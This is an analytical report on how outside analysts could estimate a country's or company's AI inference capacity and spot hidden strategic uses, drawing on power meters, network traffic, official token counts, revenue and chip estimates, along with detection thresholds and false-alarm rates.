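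Kimpson didn't test whether the current can reveal the purpose of the work. A model that reads a customer's contracts and one that reads intercepted letters both do prefill followed by decode. The current also changes for unrelated reasons. When a detector learned from about four minutes of decode, it wrongly flagged 11% of the rest of that recording and 29% of decode on other days. Such day-to-day variation in the same model doing the same work could easily hide a difference in purpose. Recording the reference over several days greatly reduced these false alarms, but a foreign analyst would rarely have even one day of known activity to learn from.

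Performance counters inside the chip can provide more detail. *Wave* (2026) uses them during inference to test an operator's claim about the size of its model. Rahman and Tajdari report that the method identifies inference workloads with 87 to 93% accuracy, but that collecting the counters makes the workload run 13 to 54 times slower. An analyst would learn little from identifying the model unless the operator used a different one for strategic work than for customers.

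Some measurements can expose users' text. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its weights for each token, and Gargiulo and Kulp cite research that reconstructs the text from the model's choice of weights. An analyst could learn the workload's purpose directly from the text, but the method requires detailed observation of the computation.

### Getting a meter into place

Almost all of these methods require a sensor on the site or readings from inside the chips. An agreement might give inspectors the right to collect this data, but a foreign intelligence service would have to get it another way, as the table shows.

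| Study | Source of the data | What it can separate | What a foreign service would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Power cable of one chip | Training, inference and non-AI work | A device inside the server |
| Kimpson | Power cable of one chip | Familiar and unfamiliar work, including prefill and decode | A device inside the server, and recordings of known work |
| Rahman and Tajdari | Sensors in the chip | Training and everything else | Access to the operator's computers |
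| *Wave* | Performance counters in the chip | Models of different sizes | Deep access to the operator's computers |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated facility meter | Work with and without a regular cycle | A fast meter on the site's power supply |
| Mishra and colleagues | Grid instruments | Changes in the pattern of power use | The electricity company's detailed records |

Records from the electricity company are probably the easiest of these to obtain, through an employee or a break-in. They would need to include frequent power readings, since billing data show only the site's total energy use. Even with the best records, the service could recognise a training cycle much more easily than a particular use of inference.

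A recorder elsewhere on the same grid might also detect a very large training run. Ko and Zhu studied how swings in AI power use can cause oscillations over a wide area, and engineers already use distant instruments to detect sudden losses of load. On 22 July 2026, for example, data centres drawing about 3,800 megawatts in the eastern United States switched to backup power after a single fault. Detecting such a large event would help an analyst estimate capacity. None of the studies here tested whether a distant recorder could identify a training run at a particular site, and ordinary inference would leave a far weaker signal.

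### Internal and customer inference

If an analyst did obtain good power records for a site and found no training cycle, the records might still contain clues about whether the site was serving customers or working for its owner. These clues follow from how inference works, and the experiments above did not test them.

One clue is how a site's power draw changes over the day. People use chatbots more when they are awake, while internal agents can work at the same rate all night, so a site that drew steady power around the clock would look less like a consumer service. But a company with customers on several continents also has a flatter load, and many paying customers run agents overnight. Operators have good reason to fill quiet hours with other work, since idle chips bring in no revenue.

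A small amount of internal use would barely change the daily load pattern. If customer demand varies between 50% and 100% of its daily peak, the highest load is twice the lowest. Adding a constant load for internal agents, equal to 3% of that peak, lowers the ratio to 1.94. An analyst would have to know the normal pattern very precisely to notice the difference.

Batch size is another possible clue. A company may keep batches small when customers are waiting, so that each reply arrives quickly. An internal job can wait, so the operator can fill batches until the chips are nearly always busy, which makes power use higher and steadier. High, steady power without a training cycle might therefore indicate bulk inference. But customers also buy bulk inference when they don't need immediate answers, and companies run it internally to test models or to generate practice attempts for reinforcement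 learning.

Agents tend to read much more text than they write, so their long inputs might appear as extra prefill. Kimpson's experiment suggests that a sensor on a single chip could detect this. The effect would be smaller for agents that keep their KV caches and read only new text. Long inputs would also be more useful for distinguishing agents from chatbots than for distinguishing a government's agents from a customer's, since a software company's coding agents also read long records.

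### How little traffic inference produces

Customer requests must enter a data centre and the answers must leave it, whereas most of the text that internal agents produce and read may stay inside. Encryption hides the content of this traffic but not its volume. An analyst with access to the cables might therefore look for a site that uses a lot of power but sends out little data.

Text takes up very little space, however. The 400,000 tokens that one rack can generate in a second come to only 1.6 megabytes, about as much as two or three high-definition video streams. Services often send each token as soon as the model generates it, with extra data to format and address it. Even at 200 bytes per token instead of four, the rack would send 80 megabytes a second, which fits comfortably on a one-gigabit connection.

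Even a whole campus serving text would send little data for the power it uses. Horinger's running buildings hold roughly as much computing power as 450 such racks. If all of it served customers at the same rate, the answers would total about 720 megabytes of text a second, or 1.4% of a 400-gigabit link's capacity. Low traffic for the power used is therefore normal for any text inference. It could help an analyst distinguish an AI site from one that streams video, but it is poor evidence that the inference is internal.

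A complete absence of customer traffic would be more informative, but it would be hard to establish because other data also crosses the network. Ten thousand agents each writing 35 tokens a second produce 1.4 megabytes a second in total. Copying Kimi K2.6's 500 gigabytes of weights to another site once would move as much data as those agents write in four days. Backups, software updates and training data would add more traffic.

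The destinations of the traffic might be more useful than its volume. A popular service exchanges data with millions of customers, while an internal project may communicate with only a few offices. But a company can receive customers' requests at one site and forward them over a private network to another, where an analyst would see traffic to only a handful of company addresses, as with an internal project. A state that used an ordinary commercial account would be even harder to identify, because its requests would arrive alongside other customers'.

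Traffic can provide better evidence of training split between sites. Two sites would ordinarily exchange terabytes at every training step, which would stand out on the link between them unless the operator used a method that exchanges results less often.

Some strategic uses also create traffic on the target's network. An agent that breaks into a network has to send commands to it, and the defenders may record them without access to the attacker's data centre. Those records could show what the agent did and how quickly it worked, but not how many other attempts the operator had made or how many tokens the agent had used to decide on each command.

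## Token volumes and revenue as measures of a country's inference capacity

Governments and companies publish some figures that analysts can use without on-site sensors. China's government announces how many tokens the country's AI models process each day, and American companies report token volumes and sales to investors. An analyst who knows how many tokens a chip can process, or what customers pay per token, can try to estimate the number of chips from these figures.

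### China's daily token count

The longest series comes from the National Data Administration (NDA), the Chinese government's data regulator. In March 2026 its head, Liu Liehong, said China's volume exceeded 140 trillion tokens a day, according to a state television report (陈, 2026, *我国日均词元调用量超过140万亿*). The earlier NDA figures in the table come from the same report, from TechNode (2025) and from the Fujian provincial government (2026).

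| Date | Tokens a day | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | 100 billion | NDA |
| Start of 2025 | 1 trillion | NDA |
| End of June 2025 | 30 trillion | NDA |
| End of 2025 | 100 trillion | NDA |
| March 2026 | 140 trillion | NDA |
| June 2026 | 175 trillion | "Official monitoring", no agency named |
| June 2026 | 500 trillion | CAICT, a state research institute |

State television reported the 500 trillion figure on 27 August, in an item that 证券时报's *我国日均词元调用量已突破500万亿* reproduced. The item named no agency and gave no definition. In October the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, published the same figure in a report on the performance of token services, according to 金融界's *国内Token日均消耗量2026年6月约500万亿，为2025年12月近4倍* (2026).

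The 175 trillion figure is harder to trace. It appears in *激增1400倍的Token背后，中国大模型正在悄悄改变什么？* (2026), a set of charts from the Chinese news site 观察者网, which describes it as the core volume under official monitoring and the 500 trillion figure as a measure with a wider industrial scope. The site names no agency for either figure.

The lower figure fits the NDA's series well, since it would mean growth of 25% in the second quarter of 2026, after 40% in the first. CAICT describes its own figure as nearly four times the December 2025 level, which implies a little over 125 trillion tokens a day in December, while the NDA reported 100 trillion. If all these numbers are right, the activity that only CAICT counts grew from about 25 trillion tokens a day to 325 trillion in six months, while everything else grew by 75%. Agents working inside companies might have multiplied that fast, but CAICT may also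 have widened its definition in the meantime.

News reports have since merged the two series. 李 (2026), in *从1000亿到500万亿*, relays a claim from a supercomputing conference that daily volume had grown 5,000-fold since early 2024. That multiple is CAICT's latest figure divided by the NDA's first. Using the 175 trillion figure instead would give 1,750-fold growth.

The official numbers for 2025 are also inconsistent. CnTechPost's *China's 2025 AI token usage hits 21.1 quadrillion amid exponential growth* (2026) reports the year's total from an official survey as 21.1 quadrillion tokens. If daily volume rose steadily from 1 trillion in January to 30 trillion at the end of June, the first half of the year accounts for about 2.8 quadrillion. The second half would then need to average 99 trillion a day, close to the year-end level. Either volume more than tripled within days of the end of June, or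 the annual total includes activity that the daily figures leave out.

CAICT also publishes a much narrower count that covers only tokens businesses use through public clouds. 经济参考报's *全国首个Token服务性能监测平台发布* (2026) puts it at about 2,000 trillion for 2025 and gives a forecast of the same amount for the first quarter of 2026 alone. That forecast averages 22 trillion a day, about a sixth of the NDA's figure for March, so most of the tokens in the national count come from other sources, such as consumer apps and companies' own use.

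ByteDance may account for most of China's tokens. CGTN, a state broadcaster, reports that ByteDance's Doubao was using more than 120 trillion tokens a day in March 2026. That would be 86% of the national total of 140 trillion, leaving 20 trillion for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek and everyone else. But *How China overtook the US in AI token usage*, from the Shanghai University of Finance and Economics, argues that the big Chinese cloud platforms, including Doubao, together fall far short of 140 trillion. ByteDance may be counting users abroad or internal work that the NDA omits, in which case the 86% is not a meaningful share.

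### American volumes and the OpenRouter rankings

The United States has no official count of tokens, so analysts have to piece one together from company statements. Google publishes these most regularly. Its parent, Alphabet, said in its third-quarter 2026 results that its model APIs, the interfaces that software developers use, were processing nearly 32 billion tokens a minute, or about 46 trillion a day. Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, gives a figure of 7 billion a minute for a year earlier.

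Developers' use of the APIs is only part of Google's load, which also includes AI summaries in search results and the Gemini app, which has a billion monthly users. In May 2026 Epoch AI cited a claim by Google that it was serving 1.2 billion tokens a second, or 72 billion a minute, across all its platforms. That figure very likely counts both input and output. The APIs were then handling 16 to 22 billion tokens a minute, roughly a fifth to a third of the total.

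SUFE cites only older figures for other American companies. Companies also report by the second, minute, day, month or half-year, so it is easy to make mistakes when comparing them. For example, *中国电信董事长柯瑞文：10月Token调用规模超120万亿* (杨, 2026) reports 120 trillion tokens for China Telecom in October 2026. That is the same number as ByteDance's, but it covers a whole month. The table converts everything to daily volumes.

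| Count | Period | As reported | Trillion tokens a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance's Doubao | March 2026 | 120 trillion a day | 120 |
| Google, all platforms | Spring 2026 | 1.2 billion a second | 104 |
| Google, model APIs | Third quarter of 2026 | 32 billion a minute | 46 |
| OpenAI | October 2025 | 8.6 trillion a day | 8.6 |
| OpenRouter | 29 June to 5 July 2026 | 46.7 trillion a week | 6.7 |
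| China Telecom | October 2026 | 120 trillion a month | 3.9 |
| Microsoft | First half of 2025 | 500 trillion in six months | 2.8 |

Epoch AI cites an estimate by the newsletter Exponential View that world volume is 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter, or about 440 trillion a day. CAICT's June count for China alone is higher, so the two figures must be based on different definitions, unless world volume rose steeply in the spring.

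Many news stories about a Chinese lead rely on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models through one account. *23.45万亿Token！中国大模型周调用量连续十周领跑，包揽榜单前六* (宋, 2026) presents OpenRouter's weekly 46.7 trillion tokens as the global total, but this is less than 4% of even the lower figure for China's own use in June.

EconoTimes' *China's AI Models Record 165.94 Trillion Token Calls as Global Volume Rises* (2026) gives a world total of 252 trillion tokens for the last full week of November, with Chinese models handling 11.9 times as many as American ones. It names no platform, but its count of 31 consecutive weeks of Chinese leads exactly continues the ten weeks that 宋 reported from OpenRouter in early July, which suggests that its data also come from OpenRouter. The supposed world total works out to 36 trillion tokens a day, less than Google's APIs alone were handling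 a month earlier.

The rankings are also weak evidence of which country's chips processed the tokens. A developer in Europe can use OpenRouter to send requests to a Chinese model with public weights that runs on an American company's servers. The size of the lead depends on the counting method. 宋's national totals cover only models in the ranking, so they exclude 41% of that week's tokens. For September, 观察者网 gives Chinese models 65% of the tokens and American ones 31%, a ratio of about two to one.

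Weekly changes can reflect which models OpenRouter lists. Owl Alpha, the fourth most used model in late June, was an anonymous test version of a Meituan model. It disappeared from the next ranking because OpenRouter removed it once Meituan released the finished model.

### Why a token is a poor unit

A chip can write far fewer tokens than it can read in the same time, but the national counts add both together, or at least aren't published with a breakdown. Reading also takes less computation when the input comes from a cache. Suppose an agent reads 128 tokens for each one it writes, and 92% of its input is cached, as in the physics tests of GPT-6 Astra. The chips then process only about 11 new tokens for every 129 in a full count, although they still have to fetch the stored results from memory.

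The size of the model matters at least as much. A token from a small model that sorts customer complaints counts the same as one from the largest model working on a proof. Prices give a rough idea of how widely the computing per token varies. According to CGTN, ByteDance charges 0.6 yuan, or about 8 cents, per million output tokens for Doubao Lite, and Anthropic charges 25 dollars for Claude Opus 4.8, about 300 times as much. Some of the difference is profit, but much of it must be computing. Wei Kai, who heads CAICT's AI institute, has said that tokens from different models differ greatly in how much intelligence they contain.

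The amount of text in a token varies by language and model. CGTN reports that Chinese text takes 11% to 64% more tokens than English on Claude and GPT models, but fewer on the Chinese models Qwen and DeepSeek. Some tokens also represent content other than text. 观察者网 estimates that a simple question uses about 1,000 tokens, a coding agent working all day about 7 million, and a 90-second AI-made drama episode 5 to 10 million. Demand for AI-made short videos could therefore raise a country's token count faster than a large amount of strategic work would.

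Finally, the number of tokens a chip can handle depends on its software. 第一财经's *我国日均词元调用量已突破500万亿* (2026) describes Mooncake, a Chinese system that uses separate groups of chips for reading prompts and writing responses. It can handle 75% more requests on the same hardware, so a company that adopted it could serve the same load with about 57% of the chips.

### From 500 trillion tokens to racks

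With these reservations, Epoch AI's throughput figures for Kimi K2.6 give a rough conversion. Five hundred trillion tokens a day is 5.8 billion a second. If users send 8 tokens for each one they receive, a ninth of the total, or 643 million a second, is output. All 48,000 Blackwell racks could produce 20 billion output tokens a second with requests of this kind, so the job would take

643 million ÷ 20 billion × 48,000 ≈ 1,540 racks.

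The same calculation for the other reported totals and longer inputs gives the following numbers of racks.

| Reported daily tokens | 8 tokens read per token written | 25 read | 128 read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 trillion | 430 | 500 | 1,210 |
| 175 trillion | 540 | 620 | 1,510 |
| 500 trillion | 1,540 | 1,780 | 4,310 |

Input length matters less here than it did for a fixed number of agents. Longer inputs greatly reduce the output per rack, but they also mean that fewer of the 500 trillion tokens are output. If all 500 trillion were output, even the shortest requests would need about 13,900 racks.

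China has few Blackwell racks, so they are only a unit of measurement here. Processing 500 trillion tokens a day would take 280,000 to 780,000 H100-equivalents. The range would be 28,000 to 78,000 if the average token came from a model that needs a tenth of Kimi K2.6's computation, and 2.8 million to 7.8 million if it came from one that needs ten times as much as K2.6.

That last range exceeds the roughly two million H100-equivalents that Chinese companies appear to own or rent. The average token in CAICT's count could therefore take at most about seven times as much computing as a Kimi K2.6 token with short inputs, or 2.6 times as much as one with very long inputs. Chips delivered in 2026 would raise these limits, but probably not enough to change the conclusion that the most demanding models produce only a minority of China's tokens. An analyst can reach this conclusion from the count without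 knowing who uses the tokens.

China's official capacity figures are another check. Xinhua's *1일 평균 사용량 140조 개 이상...中 토큰 경제, 新 성장 동력으로 부상* (2026) reports 2,185 exaFLOP per second of AI computing capacity at the end of June, 177% more than a year earlier. (An exaFLOP is a billion billion operations.) The article doesn't specify the number format. This capacity is equivalent to 1.1 million H100s if the figure counts 8-bit operations, or 2.2 million if it counts 16-bit operations, which an H100 performs at half the speed. Xinhua also reports that 71.4% of the country's computing facilities were in use, but this covers all kinds of computing and may not measure how busy the AI chips are.

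Announcements about single sites are easier to convert into hardware estimates, but the estimates are no more precise. The Beijing municipal government's *Beijing's First Token Factory Reaches Daily Capacity of 1.4 Trillion Tokens* (2026) describes a facility that could account for 0.3% of the 500 trillion. The facility would need 4 to 12 racks to run a model like Kimi K2.6 at that capacity, though one rack might be enough if the model were small enough.

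All these conversions start from a daily average, but an operator needs enough chips for the busiest hour. They also assume that users accept 35 tokens a second. 金融界 reports that Chinese services averaged 78 tokens a second in August 2026, twice as fast as in 2025. Faster replies generally require more chips for the same number of tokens.

### From sales to chips

Revenue offers two routes to a number of chips. One goes through tokens:

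tokens = revenue ÷ average price per token
chips = tokens per second ÷ tokens per second from each chip.

The other starts from what the company pays for computing:

chips = yearly spending on computing ÷ (hourly price of a chip × 8,760 hours).

Anthropic's sales were running at about $30 billion a year in early 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Suppose all of this came from Claude Opus 4.8 at its list price of $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, and that customers send 25 tokens for each one they receive, with 80% of the input read from a cache at a tenth of the usual price. Then 26,000 tokens cost 6 cents, and $30 billion a year buys about 36 trillion tokens a day. A model like Kimi K2.6 would need about 130 racks to process them, or 1,300 with the tenfold allowance for a more demanding model. That is 23,000 to 230,000 H100-equivalents.

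The second route gives a very different answer, 340,000 to 1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI considers gross margins of 40% to 80% for Anthropic, which would put the cost of serving customers at 6 to 18 billion dollars, enough to pay for that many H100-equivalents at 2 dollars an hour each.

The two ranges don't overlap. Subscribers often pay less per token than the list price, so Anthropic probably processes more tokens than its sales suggest. Real servers also run below their top speed and have spare capacity outside busy hours, and part of the serving cost covers things other than chips. The second method is more reliable because it needs no token count, but the analyst must know the company's margin and what it pays for chips.

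Rental prices for AI chips vary a great deal. Epoch AI estimates that Meta paid about 1.34 dollars an hour per H100-equivalent for chips it rented at the end of 2025. SpaceX has agreed to rent Google about 280,000 H100-equivalents from October 2026 for 920 million dollars a month, or about 4.50 dollars an hour each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend 50 billion dollars on computing in 2026. That would pay for an average of 2.9 million H100-equivalents at 2 dollars an hour, but only 1.3 million at 4.50 dollars.

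Token prices matter even more in comparisons between countries. 金融界 gives an average price of 13.46 yuan for Chinese models released or sold in 2026, after adjustments to make prices comparable, and about 117.8 yuan for foreign ones. A Chinese company would therefore have to process nearly nine times as many tokens as a foreign one to earn the same revenue. The Chinese average had almost doubled since the second half of 2025, so revenue could have almost doubled without any increase in use. The price difference is smaller on OpenRouter, where Chinese models accounted for 65% of tokens but 30% of spending in September. Developers there paid about 4.3 times as much per token for other models.

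Much of the inference in the national count brings in no direct revenue. If the average Chinese price is quoted per million tokens, as is usual, 500 trillion tokens a day would be worth about 2.5 trillion yuan (340 billion dollars) a year at that price, eleven times Anthropic's sales in early 2026. The same tokens would bring in about 8 billion dollars a year at Doubao Lite's prices. Free chatbots, cheap models, cached input and companies' own use probably contribute to the difference, but no published figures show how much each accounts for.

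China Telecom's token volume has grown much faster than the related revenue. 杨 reports that the company's monthly token volume had grown about 15-fold since the start of the year, while its revenue from intelligent services was more than 70% higher than a year earlier. That revenue includes other services, so the two figures don't cover quite the same business, but an analyst who tracked only revenue would still have missed most of the growth in inference.

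Because of accounting differences, the same customer spending can also add different amounts to two AI companies' revenue. When a customer uses Claude through Amazon's cloud, Anthropic records the whole payment as revenue and treats Amazon's share as an expense. When a customer used an OpenAI model through Microsoft's cloud before 2026, OpenAI recorded only 20% of the payment. Since a renegotiation in April 2026, OpenAI has received no share of Microsoft's sales, so this use no longer adds to its revenue, even though Microsoft's chips still do the same work.

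Securities filings help, but they rarely report the figures an analyst needs separately. In its filing to go public, SpaceX disclosed that spending on "infrastructure and cloud computing" for its AI business rose by about 1.8 billion dollars in 2025. That category includes both rented chips and the upkeep of the company's own sites. After comparing several other lines in the filing, Epoch AI could only narrow cloud spending to between 1 and 2 billion dollars, enough to rent roughly 57,000 to 114,000 H100-equivalents.

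### What the five American laboratories have

Epoch AI combined power figures, chip purchases, spending and site counts to produce its September 2026 estimates of the five laboratories' computing power at the end of 2025.

| Laboratory | H100-equivalents | 90% interval | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Power capacity OpenAI disclosed |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google's chips and an estimate of the laboratory's share |
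| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | OpenAI's estimate of Anthropic's power capacity |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta's chips and an estimate of the laboratory's share |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Chips at its Memphis sites |

The documentation gives a slightly higher figure for SpaceXAI, 635,000, with an interval of 587,000 to 787,000.

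Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI is the best supported. OpenAI disclosed 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI converted this into a chip count using the mix of chips Nvidia had been selling. As a check, Epoch AI also made an estimate from OpenAI's reported cloud spending, 16.3 billion dollars in 2025, and got 1.64 million H100-equivalents, only 6% lower than the power-based estimate. For the end of 2024, the spending method gave 506,000, almost a third more than the 384,000 from the power method. Both methods could be missing the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers, which might add as much as 25%.

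Anthropic's figure comes from a memo in which OpenAI, a competitor, told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. By that figure, Anthropic had about three quarters as much capacity as OpenAI but spent only 42% as much on cloud computing. Cheaper chips and rapid growth late in the year could explain some of the difference. The estimates for Google DeepMind and Meta depend heavily on how the parent companies divide their chips between the laboratories and other work, such as advertising. Neither company discloses this split in detail.

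There is little published evidence on how the laboratories divide their computing power between research and serving customers. OpenAI split its computing power roughly evenly in 2025, with about 900,000 H100-equivalents for research and training, after giving research the larger share in 2024. Most of Anthropic's spending on computing in 2025 went to research and training. Epoch AI has only weak evidence, based on Alphabet's spending on shared AI research, that Google DeepMind had about a million H100-equivalents for research. It gives no split for Meta or SpaceXAI in 2025.

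These numbers cover the chips available to each laboratory, including any idle ones. They also go out of date quickly. By mid-2026 SpaceX's sites held about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, more than twice SpaceXAI's total at the end of 2025, and Anthropic was renting some of them.

Google's token count can be compared with an independent estimate of its chips. Google served 104 trillion tokens a day across its platforms. With a model like Kimi K2.6, that would take 320 to 900 racks, or 58,000 to 160,000 H100-equivalents, which is 4% to 10% of Google DeepMind's estimated total. With the tenfold allowance, the share would be 37% to 102%. So even for the company with the most regular token figures, the count is consistent with serving customers on anywhere from almost none of the laboratory's chips to all of them.

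### What these figures can limit

Analysts can use a company's power capacity and spending to estimate an upper limit on how much inference it could run, typically to within a factor of two. Chinese AI companies publish less about either, so an analyst would usually have to estimate the limit from chip supplies and data centres instead. Token counts can rule out some combinations of volume and model size, as they do for China, but they can't be used to set an upper limit on capacity, because chips that are idle, training a model or working on something secret add nothing to a published total.

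Even if the count included a strategic use, the total might not change noticeably. Ten thousand agents that each write 35 tokens a second, and read 128 tokens for every token they write, would process 3.9 trillion tokens a day. That is 0.8% of CAICT's June figure, which CAICT gives only as "about" 500 trillion. The unexplained difference between the two June figures is 83 times the agents' daily total.

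A million agents of the same kind would use 390 trillion tokens a day, more than twice the lower June figure. If they ran on commercial services that reported honestly, the national count would jump. But the state that runs the agents also decides what its statisticians count and publish. A jump could equally come from a change in definition, as may have happened with CAICT's figure.

An analyst who instead looked for companies that spend much more on computing than their sales can explain could pick out one that was using investors' money for ordinary research and training. Anthropic did this in 2025, when it spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing and had revenue of $4.5 billion.

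## Separating a strategic use from commercial serving load

Comparing a company's spending with its sales is one form of a more general method. An analyst estimates how much computing power the company is using, subtracts what its customers and its ordinary research need, and treats the remainder as a possible strategic use:

hidden use = capacity in use − serving load − ordinary research.

Outsiders have to estimate all three quantities on the right, and an error in any of them carries over into the result.

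### How large a hidden use must be

The typical size of an estimate's error is its standard deviation, written σ. If the three errors are independent, they combine as

σ²(hidden use) = σ²(capacity) + σ²(serving) + σ²(research).

The result is therefore less certain than any of the estimates that go into it. Its error also grows with the size of the company's whole fleet, no matter how small the hidden use is.

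Take OpenAI at the end of 2025, for which Epoch AI's 90% interval runs from 1.25 to 2.19 million H100-equivalents. As Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) explains, the researchers draw each uncertain input at random many times, calculate a total each time, and report the 5th and 95th percentiles. In a normal distribution these percentiles are 3.29 standard deviations apart, so

σ = (2.19 − 1.25) million ÷ 3.29 ≈ 286,000.

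A common rule is to take a result seriously only if it is at least two standard deviations above zero. By that rule, a hidden use at OpenAI would need about 571,000 H100-equivalents to be detectable, which is about a third of the central estimate of 1.74 million. This assumes the analyst knows exactly how much compute goes to serving and research.

Ten thousand agents with very long inputs need about 6,000 H100-equivalents, or 61,000 with the tenfold allowance for a more demanding model. To detect a use of 6,000, the analyst would have to know the fleet's size to within about 0.2%. A million agents would need about 612,000 without the allowance, which is just over the threshold.

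The analyst would miss even a use exactly at the threshold half the time, because the error is as likely to lower the estimate as to raise it. To be caught nine times in ten, a use would have to be about 3.3 standard deviations in size, or 940,000 H100-equivalents, which is more than half the fleet. Errors in the other two estimates raise the threshold further. Suppose research takes 900,000 H100-equivalents and customers the other 840,000, roughly OpenAI's split in 2025, and the analyst's estimate of each has a standard deviation of 20%. The combined standard deviation is then 377,000 H100-equivalents, and the two-standard-deviation threshold rises to 43% of the fleet.

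For the other American laboratories, the error in capacity alone gives thresholds from 15% of the fleet at SpaceXAI, whose chips were at well-studied sites, to 63% at Meta. The threshold for Huawei's campus at Horinger is 79%. These percentages are rough because some of the intervals are lopsided. Epoch AI also acknowledges some guesswork in its inputs, so the real errors may be larger.

The three errors may not be independent either. If an analyst estimates serving and research as shares of the total that add up to 100%, the remainder is zero whatever the company is doing. The analyst needs a separate estimate of serving, but estimates from tokens or sales are poor. The analyst must also estimate how many of the company's chips are idle.

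### Watching for changes

Much of the error in a capacity estimate stays the same from month to month. An analyst who has the wrong chip type for a site in March will probably still have it wrong in April, and the mistake largely cancels when the analyst compares the two months. If r is the correlation between the errors in the two estimates, the error in the difference is

σ(change) = σ(level) × √(2(1 − r)).

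Comparing estimates is more precise than measuring a single level if r is above 0.5. With r = 0.95, the error for OpenAI falls from 286,000 to about 90,000, and a sudden increase equal to 10% of the fleet would be detectable. With r = 0.99, a sudden increase of 5% would be detectable.

Averaging frequent readings can reduce the error further. Suppose a site draws 100 megawatts, and its daily average typically varies by 3 megawatts for unrelated reasons. The 34 racks that 10,000 agents need would add 4 to 5 megawatts. That is too small for an analyst to detect by comparing one day with another, because the change would have to be 8.5 megawatts to reach two standard deviations. Comparing two 30-day averages lowers that threshold to 1.5 megawatts, provided the site isn't growing and the daily variations are independent.

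This approach can't detect a strategic use that was already running at the first reading. It can also fail if the operator moves busy chips from customers to its own agents, because the site's total power use may hardly change. The serving load does change in that case, and an analyst with an ordinary customer account can measure part of that change from abroad by testing daily how fast the service replies and how soon it imposes usage limits.

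Growth in computing capacity is a bigger obstacle. Epoch AI's power-based estimates of OpenAI's capacity rose from 384,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 to 1.74 million a year later, an average of 3,700 a day. Ten thousand agents would use less than two days' worth of that growth, or about 16 days' worth with the tenfold allowance. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the chipmaker Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, twice as many as in the second.

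An analyst would have the best chance of distinguishing strategic use from commercial load when a sudden change at a site of fixed capacity coincides with a significant outside event, such as the start of a military crisis.

### False alarms

Even a fairly accurate method produces mostly false alarms if strategic uses are rare. Suppose a country has 500 computing sites, five of which host a strategic use. The analyst's method flags 90% of the real cases and wrongly flags 5% of the other sites. On average it produces 4.5 true alerts and 24.75 false ones, so

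share of alerts that are true = 4.5 ÷ (4.5 + 24.75) ≈ 15%.

All these numbers are invented, and the two rates are generous. Classifiers achieved similar rates in experiments with power readings, but they were separating training from inference, which is easier.

The alerts would still help the analyst decide where to look, by narrowing 500 sites, of which 1% are real, to about 29, of which 15% are real. An agency could afford to buy more satellite images of 29 sites or try to recruit someone who works at one, but it couldn't responsibly tell a head of government that any one of them was preparing a cyber attack.

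If the analyst added a second method with the same error rates and counted only sites that both methods flagged, the share of true alerts would rise to 77%, provided the two methods' mistakes were independent. But several methods could wrongly flag a site for the same reason. For example, a bank that runs software agents all night might have unusually steady power use, few visible customers and more chips than its sales explain.

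Repeating the test has a similar problem. If the false alarms come from random variation, testing every month produces about 300 a year. If they come from lasting peculiarities of certain sites, the same 25 or so sites trigger them each month. The agency can investigate those sites once and then ignore them, but it would miss a strategic use that later moved into one of them.

### Automated research and government sites

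Automated AI research on the scale of a whole fleet is the use most likely to exceed these thresholds. With the tenfold allowance, a million research agents would need about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, as many as all five American laboratories together had at the end of 2025. To run them, a company would have to obtain many more chips or take most of its existing ones away from customers, and either would be hard to conceal.

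Outsiders would still not know the purpose of the computation, because laboratories already run large numbers of agents for ordinary research. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. At that rate, three-month-old figures would be too low by a factor of about eight. There may be far more commercial agents. Stewart's (2026) upper estimate, in *The Epoch Brief*, is that nearly 2 billion AI agents could soon exist if they run on cheap models.

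Better chips also reduce the share of a fleet that a given number of agents needs. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (November 2026) that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold while its 8-bit computing power grew only 2.6-fold. Counting only H100-equivalents, which leave out memory and the links between chips, would therefore underestimate the growth in agent capacity by a factor of about 1.8. Without the tenfold allowance, a million agents would have needed 35% of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025. If the fleet's capacity for agents then grew at the world's rate, they would need less than 8% a year later.

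A dedicated government site is easier to interpret. If a ministry or an army owns a data centre that has no customers, the analyst has no serving load to subtract. The analyst needs to find the site, identify its owner and estimate its capacity. Even an estimate wrong by 40% would put a useful limit on what the government could run there.

Such a site could still be doing weather forecasts, weapons simulations or a training run. It might also be too small to attract attention. The 34 racks for 10,000 agents would draw 5 to 7 megawatts including cooling, which an existing government computing centre might be able to supply. For a larger project, a state could use one of its own companies. China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026) reports that China Mobile, a state-owned telephone company, has more than 7 gigawatts of contracted capacity in AI data centres. The 340 racks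 with the tenfold allowance would draw less than 1% of that.

### Shortages and prices

If a company has no spare chips, it has to divert chips from serving customers to any strategic use. It may then raise prices, tighten usage limits or let the service slow down, all of which outsiders can observe. Watching for these changes seems promising because supply has often been tight. Epoch AI's rough estimate from May 2026 was that token demand was growing about tenfold a year, more than twice as fast as agent capacity by Li's figure. Anthropic had already cut customers' quotas at peak hours and begun rewarding them for working at other times. In October dpa-AFX's *Anthropic Faces Cloud Capacity Challenges As AI Spending Soars* (2026) reported that the company was struggling to get enough capacity from Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

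Tight supply also makes shortages common, so a new one is weak evidence of a strategic use. Suppose OpenAI took 61,000 of the 840,000 H100-equivalents serving its customers, or 7%. If capacity stayed fixed, demand growing tenfold a year would produce the same shortfall in about 12 days. Taking 6,000 would bring the shortage forward by little more than a day.

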